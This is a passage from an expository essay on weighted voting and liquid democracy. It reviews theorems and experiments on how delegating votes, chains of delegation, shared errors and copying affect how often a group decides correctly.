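log((α + k) / (β + m − k)).

The numbers α and β describe what the group believed before the test, as if the member had already given α right answers and β wrong ones. For a cooperative where competence averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, α is 57 and β is 38.

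A member who scores 30 out of 40 gets a weight of 1.10 from the raw score. This is 2.7 times the weight of an average member, which implies that one other member should delegate to the high scorer. Including the prior beliefs lowers the weight to 0.59, or 1.5 times the average, which implies that nobody should delegate. With a score of 150 out of 200, the ratio is 2.1 even after this correction, so one delegation would be justified.

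Berend and Kontorovich compared such rules in simulations with five voters whose competences ranged from 0 to 1. The corrected weights did best at every test length. The raw log-odds needed about 60 questions per voter to beat a cruder rule that weights each voter by how far their score is above one half. These groups were unusually well suited to weighting, since many voters were less accurate than a coin flip and simple majority voting was right only half the time. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) also sets weights from assessment scores, but limits each person's influence.

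Bai and colleagues prove that a group will be right as often as it expects to be if it uses estimates that are right on average, meaning that members with an estimate of 0.7 actually average 0.7. The highest raw scores fail this condition because luck inflates them, but the corrected scores meet it if the prior beliefs are accurate.

The group would still do better if it knew the true values, though not by much. If the supposed expert is equally likely to be at 0.8 or 0.6, weights based on the average of 0.7 make the cooperative right 72.1% of the time. Learning the true value before setting the weights would raise this to 74.4%, so the cooperative should expect a perfect background check on this person to add at most 2.3 points. The general limit that Bai and colleagues derive would allow a gap of up to 4.7 points here.

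Bai and colleagues also suggest, from a numerical example with four voters, that overestimating someone usually does more harm than underestimating them. In the cooperative, it depends on the person's true ability. If the group overestimates a true 0.8 expert, it loses at most 0.5 points, but if it underestimates them it can lose 5.4. With an ordinary 0.6 member, it can lose 8.3 points by overestimating them and loses nothing by underestimating them, as long as the estimate stays above one half. Overestimates are therefore the bigger worry when real experts are rare, which seems likely in a group that chooses its delegates by reputation.

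Rough weights can work well when members differ a lot. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, consider five voters with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The group is right 82% of the time with equal weights and 90% with ideal weights. If a judge who is right only 60% of the time sets the weights by how often each voter agrees with the judge, the group is right 89.8% of the time. The judge underestimates everyone, but still gives the best voter about four times the weight of each of the three weakest. But the example uses exact rates of agreement, which a judge this weak would need hundreds of questions to measure well.

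*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that weighting votes, even with random errors in the weights, can correct the decisions of almost any large group whose members are too often wrong. If half the members have a 0.6 probability of being right and the other half 0.38, the average is 0.49, and a large group voting directly will almost certainly choose wrongly. Giving the better half an average of 1.5 votes each raises the weighted average to 0.51. Random errors in individual weights largely cancel out if the group is large enough, as long as the weights still favour the better half overall.

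### When equal weights do better

Equal weights are ideal when no one is much better than the rest. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* shows that, in a group with an odd number of members, the log-odds rule and simple majority voting give the same decision if the weakest possible majority outweighs everyone else. In the cooperative, three ordinary members must outweigh the expert and the other ordinary member, which they do as long as the expert's probability of being right is below 0.69.

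Any differences in the estimated weights can then only do harm. Abramowitz and Mattei cite simulations by Baharad and colleagues in which ideal weights did only a little better than equal ones, and how much better depended on how much competence varied. If ideal weights help so little, weights estimated from a short test could easily do worse than equal ones.

Equal weights are also safer than log-odds weights when the group assumes that errors are independent but its highly rated members share theirs, because log-odds weights then give extra votes to a single opinion. Equal weights don't help when the low-rated members share their errors. Strnad imagines one voter who is right 73% of the time and a crowd who are each right 52.5% of the time. Log-odds weights give the better voter ten times the weight of each of the others. But if the others all repeat the same post, they act as a single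 weak voter. Under log-odds weights, 11 of them are enough to outvote the better voter and reduce the group's accuracy to 52.5%, and under equal weights it would take even fewer.

Shapley and Grofman suggest treating voters who share their errors as a bloc, and giving the bloc one weight based on how often it is right. In the earlier group, three members follow the same handbook and are right 60% of the time, while two others judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. Under direct voting, the three followers always win, so the group is right 60% of the time. If the followers count as one voter, the two independent members decide whenever they agree, and the followers break ties. The group is then right 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 83.2% of the time.

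Whole-vote delegation can produce the same decisions. If two followers each delegate to a different independent member, those members cast two votes each and the remaining follower casts one. The group loses no information, because the remaining follower votes as the other two would have.

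## How errors spread through chains of delegation

In the examples so far, each vote moved only once. When delegates can pass votes on, a member who delegates chooses only the first delegate in the chain. Each delegate who passes votes on chooses the next person, and that choice moves every vote the delegate has collected.

Suppose the cooperative has nine members. On the wiring, Maria has a competence of 0.7, Nils has 0.5, and the other seven have 0.6. Direct voting is right 73.4% of the time. If three of the seven delegate to Maria and she votes, the group is right 71.0% of the time. If one of those three picks Nils by mistake, the group is right 70.9% of the time. But if all three choose Maria and she mistakenly passes her four votes to Nils, he casts five of the nine votes and the group is right only 50% of the time. None of the three members chose Nils, and they may not know that he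 has their votes.

### From chains to voting weights

Chains can also undo a mistake. Becker and colleagues give an example with seven voters, three of whom vote while the other four delegate.

| Voter | Competence | Decision | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Votes | 2 |
| 2 | 0.65 | Delegates to 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | Delegates to 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Votes | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Delegates to 6 | 0 |
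| 6 | 0.35 | Delegates to 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | Votes | 3 |

To find how often the group is right, Becker and colleagues put those who vote in any order and go through them one at a time. Let F(t, i) be the probability that the i-th of them and everyone after cast at least t correct votes between them. Then

F(t, i) = p_i · F(t − w_i, i + 1) + (1 − p_i) · F(t, i + 1),

where p_i is that person's competence and w_i is their voting weight. F is 1 once t falls to zero or below, and 0 if nobody is left to vote and t is still positive.

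The group needs four correct votes out of seven. If voter 1 is right, which happens 90% of the time, the group needs two more, and voter 4 always supplies them. If voter 1 is wrong, voter 4's two votes aren't enough, so voter 7 must also be right, which happens 80% of the time. The group therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, compared with 0.856 under direct voting.

Voter 5 chose badly, because voter 6 is the less competent of the two. The choice did no harm because voter 6 passed both votes to voter 7. If voter 6 had cast them instead, the group would have been right 93.5% of the time.

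The recursion also takes much less computation than checking every combination of right and wrong votes. With 30 people voting, there are more than a billion combinations. The number of steps in the recursion grows only with the square of the group's size, because it reuses earlier results.

### One delegate in a group of 1,001

In a group of 1,001 voters who each have a competence of 0.55, direct voting is right about 99.9% of the time. If one member instead has a competence of 0.8 and ends up casting 501 votes through chains of delegation, the average competence behind the votes rises from 0.55 to about 0.68. But the group is then right only 80% of the time, which makes its error rate more than 200 times as high as under direct voting.

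The delegate doesn't need a majority to do this damage. The table uses a normal approximation and assumes that everyone else votes directly.

| Votes cast by the 0.8 member | Group is right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 87.4% |
| 200 | 80.0% |
| 501 | 80.0% |

Under direct voting, the correct side typically gets about 550 votes, 50 more than it needs. If one delegate controls 100 votes and is wrong, the correct side loses about 55 votes it would otherwise have had, which is more than its margin. A delegate with 200 votes, less than a fifth of the total, effectively decides the outcome alone. Under the log-odds rule, the best number of votes for this delegate is six.

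### The theorem of Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia

In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia ask whether any rule for delegating votes can avoid such losses. They place the voters in a network of who knows whom. A voter approves of a contact whose competence exceeds the voter's own by at least a fixed margin, and can delegate only to approved contacts. With a margin of 0.15, Alice, whose competence is 0.6, approves of Bob at 0.8 and Carla at 0.9, but not of Evelyn at 0.7. Voters therefore never delegate to anyone less competent than themselves. This assumption is deliberately generous to delegation, because that makes a negative result more striking.

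A rule is local if each voter's decision depends only on who their contacts are and which ones they approve of. "Delegate to a random approved contact" is local, but "delegate to an approved contact who won't pass the vote on" is not, because it requires knowing what other people will do.

Kahng and colleagues set two requirements for a good rule:

- Positive gain: for every large enough group size, there is at least one network on which the rule beats direct voting by some fixed amount.
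- Do no harm: the most accuracy the rule can lose, on any network, shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

No local rule satisfies both conditions, even though each is weak. The first mainly excludes rules under which nobody delegates, and the second still permits losses in small groups.

Delegating to a more accurate member can make a large group less accurate. In one star-shaped network, the member at the centre is right 80% of the time, and the others, who know only the centre, are right two thirds of the time. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain to be right if everyone votes directly, but stays at 80% if everyone delegates to the centre.

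Even if a local rule tells members not to delegate when they have only one approved contact, it can have positive gain only if voters delegate with positive probability in some other situation, say when they approve two of their ten contacts. Kahng and colleagues build a network where many voters are in that situation and all have the same two approved contacts. They add unconnected voters whose competence is just high enough for direct voting to succeed almost every time. When both approved contacts are wrong, they hold so many delegated votes that the remaining voters can't form a correct majority.

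If each of the two contacts is right 80% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, so the rule's loss is about four percentage points. Making the group larger doesn't reduce this loss. Letting voters rank their approved contacts wouldn't help, because the popular contacts are equally competent.

The problem is that voters can't see how many others are delegating to the same person. A member with one better-informed neighbour can't tell whether her vote would be that neighbour's second or nine-hundredth. A central rule that caps each delegate's votes can satisfy both requirements, provided nobody's competence is too close to 0 or 1.

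That condition excludes cases where a single delegation does lasting harm. Suppose 500 voters are always right, 499 are always wrong, and the other two are right with probabilities of one third and two thirds. The group needs one more correct vote for a majority, so under direct voting it decides correctly if either of the two is right, which happens 78% of the time. If the weaker one delegates to the stronger, the group decides correctly only 67% of the time. The same loss occurs with any number of voters split this way.

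The theorem is about the worst network for each rule, and many networks are safer. In *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) prove that simple local rules can beat direct voting when everyone knows everyone, when each member has the same number of randomly chosen contacts, or when the number of contacts per member is capped. They conclude that liquid democracy works best when members have similar numbers of contacts. They also show that local delegation does no harm if no member's competence is close to 0 or 1 and the number of members who delegate is below roughly the square root of the group's size. In a group of 10,000, fewer than about 100 members could delegate, so delegation is safe mainly because it changes so few votes.

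### When a less competent delegate is the better choice

In *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, Caragiannis and Micha (2019) challenge the assumption that voters delegate to someone better. A voter who is right only 10% of the time will usually believe the wrong answer, so someone who is right 70% of the time will look badly misinformed to them. They therefore propose a model in which voters delegate to people who confirm their intuition. Voters who are right more than half the time delegate to someone better, and those who are right less than half the time delegate to someone even worse.

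Delegating to someone less competent can help a group. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (Butterworth and Booth, 2023) discusses an example with 1,001 voters, 500 of whom are always wrong, so the other 501 must all be right for the group to succeed. Suppose 500 of those 501 are each right 99% of the time and know only the last one, who is right 98% of the time. If they all vote directly, all 501 are right less than 1% of the time. If the 500 delegate to the slightly less competent person, the group is right 98% of the time, because its success then depends on one person being right instead of 501.

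In the second example, two members of a small group must each choose a delegate. If both choose the more competent person available, that person decides alone and the group is right 70% of the time. If one picks someone less competent, the group is right 85% of the time, because the delegates can correct each other.

Caragiannis and Micha prove that finding the best set of delegations is computationally hard, even for a planner who knows everyone's competence. They argue that voters acting separately are therefore unlikely to find it.

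Butterworth and Booth reply that people delegate out of trust rather than to confirm a hunch. A doctoral student who is likely to get a mathematical question wrong would still delegate to a professor rather than to an undergraduate. Butterworth and Booth also argue that most delegations are standing arrangements made before the question came up, so the delegator has no hunch to confirm. They estimate that about 90% of delegations in a mature system would be standing ones, but they extrapolate from Germany's Pirate Party, whose published figures don't separate standing delegations from new ones.

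The argument about trust is plausible, but it doesn't establish that people trust the right person. Butterworth and Booth expect voters to learn from past results who the charlatans are, but they can do this only if the correct answers become known. The professionals' workshops showed that people can agree on who the experts are without being able to pick out the most accurate.

Butterworth and Booth also argue that the awkward networks would be small parts of a much larger one, where the jury theorem would make the right result almost certain. They rely on limits that spread votes across many delegates, and on those delegates being right more than half the time. A large group would do well under those conditions if errors were also independent, but Kahng and colleagues had already shown that voters who act only on what they see around them can't be sure votes will be spread this way. The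 reply about computation is more convincing, because a voting system is worth using if it does better than the one it replaces, even if it doesn't find the best possible delegations.

### How imperfect choice can spread votes out

In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues study voters who choose delegates partly at random rather than in the worst possible pattern. Each voter's competence is drawn at random. Whether a voter delegates can depend on their own competence, and whom they choose can depend on both people's competence. Anyone may choose anyone, since people may have heard of an expert they don't know.

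Delegations can form a loop, as when two members delegate to each other and neither votes. The researchers cautiously treat everyone in a loop as wrong. LiquidFeedback, the software that the Pirate Party used, ignores such loops, according to *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work.

Berinsky and colleagues prove that delegation does no harm in a large group if two conditions almost always hold:

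- The largest voting weight becomes a smaller and smaller share of the group as the group grows.
- Delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least some fixed amount, however large the group is.

The first condition keeps any one person's error from deciding the result, so the share of correct votes is close to the average competence. The second makes that average higher than it would be under direct voting. Delegation produces a large gain when it raises the average from below one half to above it.

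The researchers then examine three models of delegation and prove that each meets both conditions.

In upward delegation, every voter is equally likely to delegate, and those who do pick a random person more competent than themselves. The votes therefore end up with many people, most of whom are less competent than the best voter but more competent than those who chose them. If half of the voters delegated and all of them chose the most competent person instead, that person would hold half of all votes, however large the group.

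How well this works depends on how many people delegate. The table gives the most competent member's expected voting weight, calculated with the researchers' formula.

| Voters who delegate | Group of 10,000 | Group of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 113 votes (1.1%) | 1,128 votes (0.1%) |
| 70% | 694 votes (6.9%) | 17,442 votes (1.7%) |
| 90% | 4,139 votes (41%) | 261,173 votes (26%) |

In every row, the share falls as the group grows, as the theorem requires. With 90% delegating, though, the group must become about 1,000 times larger to halve the share. Butterworth and Booth expect delegations to make up about 90% of the vote in a stable system. If people delegate as this model assumes, the first condition offers little protection at that rate to a group of realistic size.

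The second model, confidence-based delegation, does not require voters to recognise experts. Less competent voters are more likely to delegate, and those who delegate choose someone at random. Suppose half of a large group has a competence of 0.5 and the other half 0.7, and that 80% of the weaker half delegate but only 20% of the stronger half do. Four fifths of the people who still vote then come from the stronger half. Their average competence is 0.66, compared with 0.6 for the whole group, and the delegated votes are spread randomly among them. The improvement comes entirely from weaker members delegating more often than stronger ones, so it depends on people knowing how competent they are.

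In the third model, general continuous delegation, everyone delegates with the same probability and is more likely to choose a more competent person. This likelihood rises gradually with competence, so nobody attracts a fixed share of the whole group.

The last two models spread votes much more widely than the first. If half of the members delegate and choose at random, each member receives on average half a vote directly, a quarter through chains of two delegations, an eighth through chains of three, and so on. With the member's own vote, the average total is two, including votes that the member passes on. Some members collect more by luck, but the largest total grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the group's size. In a group of a million, it may reach a few dozen, while the best member receives more than 1,000 in the first model.

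In the researchers' own experiments, people's choices resembled the second and third models more than the first. Evidence from real platforms also offers some support. Interaktive Demokratie's *PERYCLES Presents Liquid Democracy Research in Paris* (2025) reports a finding by Grossi and Nitsche that influence shrinks exponentially as votes pass along chains. Nitsche isn't a neutral observer, having co-written a book on LiquidFeedback. Short chains also don't prevent concentration, because in a star everyone delegates directly to the same person.

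These results don't contradict the theorem of Kahng and colleagues. A network that is disastrous for a rule can be very unlikely to arise if people choose partly at random from the whole group. But the guarantees are for large groups with independent errors, and they assume that only competence affects who receives votes. A famous member who attracts a fixed share of all delegations, regardless of competence, would break the first condition.

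### Misinformed members and thin networks

Becker and colleagues studied how hard it is to find the best delegations when each member lists the contacts they would accept as a delegate and a planner who knows everyone's competence chooses among them. They prove that no fast method can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best achievable accuracy unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

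The proof uses networks in which members have few contacts and some are misinformed, meaning that their competence is below one half. If competences or connections meet certain conditions that rule out one of these problems, a fast method can guarantee at least half of the best achievable accuracy. When nobody is misinformed, direct voting is enough, because a group with an odd number of such voters is right at least half the time.

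Misinformation and thin networks do more harm together because misinformed members need a connection to someone more competent to whom they can delegate. Suppose a cooperative has 101 members. Sixty have seen only the new sockets and have a 40% chance of voting correctly, while the other 41 have seen the old cable and have a 70% chance. If everyone votes directly, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

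If the two sides know each other well, 41 of the misinformed members can each delegate to a different informed one. The group is then right about 99% of the time. But if the 60 misinformed members know only one another, they can't delegate to anyone who is right more than half the time. If the best of them has a competence of 0.45 and the other 59 delegate to that person, every delegated vote moves to someone more competent. Yet the group's accuracy falls to 45%, because that one misinformed member holds 60 votes and outvotes all 41 informed ones.

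Such networks seem likely wherever people get both their information and their acquaintances from the same place, but they are hard cases rather than typical ones. In simulations by Becker and colleagues, simple delegation methods, including some that left delegation decisions to individual voters, beat direct voting on a large class of networks.

### When delegates react to the same news

The calculations so far in this section assume that voters' errors are independent. In the earlier model by Gilbert and colleagues, a public report arrives after delegation but before the vote. The report may help or mislead, so it correlates the errors of everyone who relies on it. Conditional on the report, errors are independent.

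In a group of nine, reliance on a shared report can turn a good delegation into a bad one. Suppose six ordinary members ignore the report and are right 60% of the time. The other three rely on it, so they are always right when it helps and right half the time when it misleads. The report is equally likely to help or mislead, so these three are each right 75% of the time. Each of them receives votes from two ordinary members.

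| | Direct voting | Each of the three casts three votes |
|---|---|---|
| Report helps | 95.9% | 100% |
| Report misleads | 66.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of the two | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| If the three had independent errors at 75% | 83.1% | 84.4% |

If the delegates' errors were independent, delegation would raise the group's accuracy by about one percentage point. With the shared report, it lowers accuracy by six points, even though the delegates' average competence is the same. The three delegates tend to be wrong at the same time, so they are less able to correct one another.

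Gilbert and colleagues' example of harm, described earlier, has a single delegate who is right 70% of the time on average. The delegate is always right when the report helps but right only 40% of the time when it misleads. In a large group, direct voting would almost certainly succeed in both cases, so when the report misleads, delegating lowers the group's chance of being right by about 60 percentage points, a larger drop than the 70% average suggests. The example has little to do with shared errors, however, because only one voter reacts to the report. The average result would be the same for any delegate who was right 70% of the time.

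Delegation can make a group much less accurate even when the delegate is, on average, slightly more accurate than the other members. Suppose ordinary members are each right 50.5% of the time, independently of one another, and one member relies on a report that is equally likely to help or mislead. That member is always right when the report helps but right only 2% of the time when it misleads, which averages 51%. A rule based on average accuracy would therefore give that member every vote. When the report misleads, the group would then be wrong 98% of the time, whereas a very large group voting directly would almost always be right.

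Gilbert and colleagues suggest delegating only to someone who is better by a set margin both when the report helps and when it misleads. In the group of nine, the ordinary members would then vote directly, because those who rely on the report are worse than the ordinary members when it misleads. The rule suits questions where the same people are better in all circumstances, but it may leave members with nobody to delegate to when the ranking reverses.

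Another proposed rule is looser and accepts a delegate who is much better than the member when the report helps and slightly worse when it misleads, or the reverse. For example, the rule might require a gain of at least 20 percentage points in one case and allow a loss of at most 10 in the other. A member who has acceptable delegates of both kinds can toss a coin to decide which kind to choose. Expected competence then rises by at least five percentage points in both cases. But this guarantees only that average competence rises, and the group still needs some way to prevent votes from becoming concentrated.

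### When members copy one another's choices

Copying can concentrate votes even when all members are equally competent. Suppose members join a group one at a time. Each new member either votes directly or picks an existing member at random and gives their own vote to whoever holds that member's vote. A delegate who has 30 votes is therefore ten times as likely to receive the next delegated vote as a delegate who has three.

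Copying is mathematically the same process as upward delegation. Berinsky and colleagues analyse upward delegation by adding voters in order of competence, starting with the best, and each new voter joins an existing bloc with a probability proportional to its size. With copying, voters are added in order of arrival. The blocs grow in the same way, but the largest expected one belongs to the earliest member instead of the most competent. If 90% of a group of 10,000 copy, the first member can expect about 41% of the votes. If competence is unrelated to order of arrival, the group loses independent judgments without raising its average competence, so the second of the two conditions fails.

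Chance can also create a clear favourite between two equally good candidates. Suppose two electricians start with one vote each, and every new member copies a randomly chosen earlier vote. As the group grows, the first electrician's share of the votes settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Half the time, one of the two ends up with at least three quarters of the votes. A latecomer could easily mistake that majority for evidence of skill, as with the neighbour who held 40 votes.

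Careful members can make the same mistake. Suppose one electrician is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and each member has a private hunch about which is better, with a 70% chance of being right. Members choose in turn and can see all earlier choices. If the first two pick the same electrician, a third member whose hunch favors the other one should still follow them, because two hunches outweigh one. Every later member is in the same position, so their choices add no new information. Economists call this an information cascade.

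The first two choices are both correct 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they differ, they cancel out and the next two members are in the same position as the first two. The group therefore ends up supporting the worse electrician about 16% of the time (0.09 / 0.58), however many members it has. If 101 members had chosen without seeing one another's choices, the better electrician would almost certainly have won a majority.

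Copying lowers the group's accuracy on the wiring from 80% to about 77%. If the 101 members each had a competence of 0.6 and made independent errors, the group would have been right about 98% of the time by voting directly. Most of the drop from 98% to 77% comes from giving one electrician a majority of the votes, and it would occur even if everyone had chosen the better electrician.

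## Whom voters choose among people they know

How far errors spread through a group depends on whom people choose as delegates, which the theory of delegation mostly had to assume. In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, Berinsky and colleagues followed their proofs with six experiments on groups whose members already knew one another. They tested whether people who know little about a subject delegate their votes, and whether they choose delegates who know more.

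### The same people under both rules

The experiments took place in 2022 and involved 168 people: company employees at two workshops (14 and 27 people), an undergraduate class (22), a research department (19) and participants at two academic conferences (36 and 50). Revel, one of the researchers, describes these groups in the 2023 thesis *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance*, which also gives several results that the article leaves to an appendix.

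Each group did four tasks, except the largest, which did 12. A task was a set of eight true-or-false questions on one topic, such as which country a landmark is in, which film a piece of music comes from, what an English idiom means or how far a tennis player will get in a tournament.

Participants read a short description of the task without seeing the questions. They then chose to answer all eight questions themselves or to name another member of the group as their delegate. Anyone who delegated went straight to the next task. At the end of the survey, everyone received the questions they had delegated, presented as "additional questions". In interviews afterwards, participants couldn't say why they had been given these questions.

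The researchers therefore had everyone's answers to every question and could count them under both rules, using the delegators' late answers only for direct voting. Both results come from the same people answering the same questions, so a difference between them can't be due to one group happening to be cleverer than another.

One weakness is that delegators answered their delegated questions last, when they may have been tired or careless. That would make them look less competent than they are and delegation look better than it is. To check for this, the researchers compared the time people spent with how often they had delegated, and were satisfied with the design.

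To measure competence, they allowed for some questions being harder than others. Their model gives the probability of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + e^(d − a)),

where a is the person's ability on the task and d is the question's difficulty. They rescaled ability to run from 0 to 1 and treated it as competence. The result was close to the plain share of correct answers, with a correlation above 0.94.

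### Who delegated, and to whom

Berinsky and colleagues counted 505 delegations in 1,096 choices, which they report as 47%. Those figures give 46%, but the group sizes and numbers of tasks imply 1,072 choices, which does give 47%. People delegated 22% of the time when the task was to recognise flags and 80% when it was to predict American basketball games.

Less competent members delegated more often. The correlation between competence and delegating was −0.17, which is very unlikely to be chance but accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The researchers also fitted a curve, in which a person with competence c delegates with probability

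1 / (1 + e^(2.24c − 1.39)).

(The published formula has the opposite sign on 1.39, but then only about 5% of people would delegate, so this is presumably a misprint.)

The researchers sorted competence into four bands, and the table applies the curve to each band. The same person can be in different bands for different tasks.

| Competence band | Average competence | Share of all members | Probability of delegating | Share of delegations received |
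|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.51 | 0.43 | 16% | 61% | 16% |
| 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.60 | 32% | 51% | 21% |
| 0.68 to 0.81 | 0.75 | 35% | 43% | 32% |
| 0.82 and above | 0.88 | 17% | 36% | 31% |

The top band received almost twice as many delegations as expected for its size. But the bottom band also received as many as expected for its size, so people seem to have been better at finding the strongest members than at avoiding the weakest. More than a third of all delegations went to the lower two bands.

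Even fairly competent members often delegated to someone less competent. Revel reports that when people in the third band delegated, 41% of their votes went to a lower band and only 26% to the top one. Random choice would have sent about 48% to a lower band and 17% to the top one. This rules out the upward model of delegation, in which every vote goes to someone more competent.

For each group and task, the researchers measured each band's popularity by comparing how often delegators chose it with how many people it contained. The rank correlation between a band's competence and its popularity was 0.17. Ignoring ties, this means that the more competent of two bands was more popular about 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation ranged from about 0.10 to 0.44 depending on how the researchers divided the scale.

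The correlation was positive for the three tasks that all six groups attempted: landmarks (0.36), film music (0.26) and idioms (0.38). It was negative for seven of the other 12 tasks, including four of the five on predicting sport. Most of these 12 tasks have data from only one group, so many of the differences are probably noise. The clearest negative result, −0.52, was for guessing when famous buildings were completed. Perhaps people know which of their colleagues watch films but not which ones can judge a building's age.

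Eight questions are also too few to measure anyone's competence precisely. The score of someone who is right two thirds of the time would vary by about 17 percentage points (one standard deviation) through luck alone, which is roughly the distance between neighbouring bands. Some people therefore reached the top band by luck. Because this blurs the differences between bands, the true links between competence and delegation are probably stronger than the measured ones.

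### What the groups gained

Delegation raised the average competence of the person casting each vote by 3.1 percentage points (standard error 0.6). Lucky answers shouldn't have inflated this figure, because people chose their delegates without seeing the questions.

The table gives a similar result. It implies that delegators had an average competence of about 0.65 and the people they chose about 0.71. Because 47% of the votes were delegated, this six-point difference raises the overall average by almost three points. About one point of that gain would have occurred even if delegators had picked names at random, because they were less competent than the typical member, and the rest came from choosing well.

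This is useful, but it does not by itself show that delegation improves decisions. The researchers compared delegation with direct voting on 256 group answers, from 32 combinations of group and task. Revel found that delegation was right 3.1 percentage points more often, a net gain of about eight correct answers. The rise in average competence was the same size by coincidence. The gain in correct answers has a standard error of 2.5 points and a p-value of 0.23, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about eight.

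The result for group answers is much less certain because most delegations don't change the group's answer. If 20 of 27 members have the right answer, the group is still right after a few votes move to better people. The two rules can produce different group answers only on close questions, and few of the 256 questions were close.

A gain of three points in average competence may also not be enough to make the group right more often. Suppose that all questions are equally hard and errors are independent. Under direct voting, a group of 27 people with a competence of 0.67 is right about 97% of the time. If about half of them delegate, leaving 13 voters with a competence of 0.70 whose votes count equally, the group is right only about 94% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty and some mislead most people, so we shouldn't expect the experiments to match this arithmetic. But it shows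 why the well-established rise in average competence isn't enough to conclude that groups are right more often, which has not been well established.

### The member with more than half the votes

Votes mostly stayed spread out. Of the people who voted directly, 15% received one delegation, 6% received two and about 5% received five or more. Berinsky and colleagues observed that the number of people who together held half the votes was roughly the square root of the group's size. In a group of 50, that is about seven people, compared with 25 under direct voting.

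In one of the 32 cases, a single person held more than half the votes, so that person's eight answers became the group's answers. This happened at the conference with 36 participants, when the task was to predict how far players would get at Wimbledon. The rank correlation for this task was −0.14, which is too uncertain to mean much but gives no sign that votes went to the better forecasters.

The researchers found no evidence of concentration in the other 31 cases. But holding half the votes is a strict test, because a delegate with far fewer can decide most close questions. Revel notes that a handful of people could often have formed a majority, and that only experiments with larger groups would show whether the same is true there.

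Loops were rare, with only four pairs of people delegating to each other, all in the groups of 27 and 50. The researchers counted these people as voting directly, which is more lenient than their theoretical assumption that everyone in a loop is wrong. They also counted people as voting directly if their delegate never finished the survey.

### The pilot

Revel, Halpern and colleagues, in *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, report an earlier pilot with a similar design, in which 101 people in six other groups answered 25 questions across five tasks. Nearly everyone succeeded at one task, following a ball hidden under moving cups, and the researchers dropped it from the main study. They also removed or rewrote questions that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

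People in the pilot delegated only 28% of the time, less often than any group in the main study. In interviews, some said they never delegated because they wanted to take part in the decision, however little they knew. In a voting system that relies on the least competent members to delegate, those who feel this way will still vote directly.

The pilot's results table gives the share of votes that were correct, counting each delegate's answers once for every vote they held.

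| Group | People | Correct votes, direct voting | Correct votes, delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 11 | 68.2% | 71.3% |
| Mixed university class | 12 | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| Graduate class | 32 | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Sports team | 14 | 74.0% | 74.8% |
| Financial association | 17 | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| Employees, students and faculty | 15 | 67.8% | 70.3% |

All six groups improved, by about two points on average. That fits the rise in average competence in the main study, but again it doesn't measure how often the majority was right. Groups whose members knew each other better didn't always gain more. The mixed class, whose members mostly didn't know one another, gained the least, and the financial association, whose members had shared an interest for at least two years, gained the most. But the sports team, some of whose members had been together for more than ten years, gained less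 than one point.

Participants in the pilot also reported how confident they were in each answer. Delegates were 6 percentage points more competent than the people who chose them, but 19 points more confident. On sports predictions, the confidence gap was 25 points, while the competence gap was only 4 and could easily have been due to chance. Revel and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes delegate to the overconfident. They are cautious about this because participants reported their confidence after choosing whether to vote or delegate, and someone who has just decided to vote may feel obliged to sound sure.

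### How much the experiments settle

Berinsky and colleagues report that less competent people delegated more, more competent people received more delegations, and votes rarely piled up on one person. This matches the behaviour assumed in the models for which they had proved that delegation does no harm in large groups. They conclude that the experiments show conditions in which groups are more likely to find the truth through liquid democracy than through direct voting.

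Mooers and colleagues call the results encouraging but object that there are few data points and that the gain over majority voting isn't significant. Their objection is right when applied to whether delegation improved the groups' decisions. Revel comes close to agreeing, writing that any advantage is small and varies a lot between tasks. If the true gain is 3.1 points, a study would need about five times as many combinations of group and task to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

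They also point out that the experiments leave out abstention, which could matter a lot. According to the fitted curve, the members who chose to vote had an average competence of about 0.69, compared with 0.67 for everyone. Ignoring the delegators would therefore have raised the average by about two points, most of the gain from delegation, without anyone holding 19 of the 36 votes.

The argument from large groups is also weaker than it looks. Average competence here was already well above one half, so delegation could add almost nothing in a large group with independent errors. A large gain is possible only where the average starts below one half. Mooers and colleagues doubt that this case makes sense if voters know their own competence, since someone who knew they were usually wrong on a yes-or-no question could vote the other way. People who have been misled don't know it, but they also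 have less reason to delegate. The experiments didn't test this, and the pilot's researchers called for harder questions on which direct voting would fail.

Colleagues and classmates may know who follows tennis, which would help them choose a delegate, whereas members of a large organisation would know much less about one another. But not everyone in these groups knew everyone else, particularly at the conferences, and knowing a colleague's work is little help in judging how well they know film music. Members of the cooperative might find it easier to identify someone who has rewired a flat.

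Nobody earned anything for a correct answer, so people had little reason to think hard about whom to choose or to answer carefully themselves. They also had nothing to gain from collecting votes, and no one campaigned or had a stake in whether a landmark was in Brazil. The experiments therefore show how people delegate when only their own impressions of their colleagues can mislead them. Choosing well would be harder if a potential delegate had a stake in the outcome, such as an electrician who wants the rewiring contract.

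## What voters do when the experts are named for them

Participants in the experiments by Berinsky and colleagues had to work out for themselves which of their acquaintances knew most. Mooers and colleagues told voters who the experts were. Their voters could still go wrong in one way, by giving a real expert too many votes.

### A theorem about delegation and abstention

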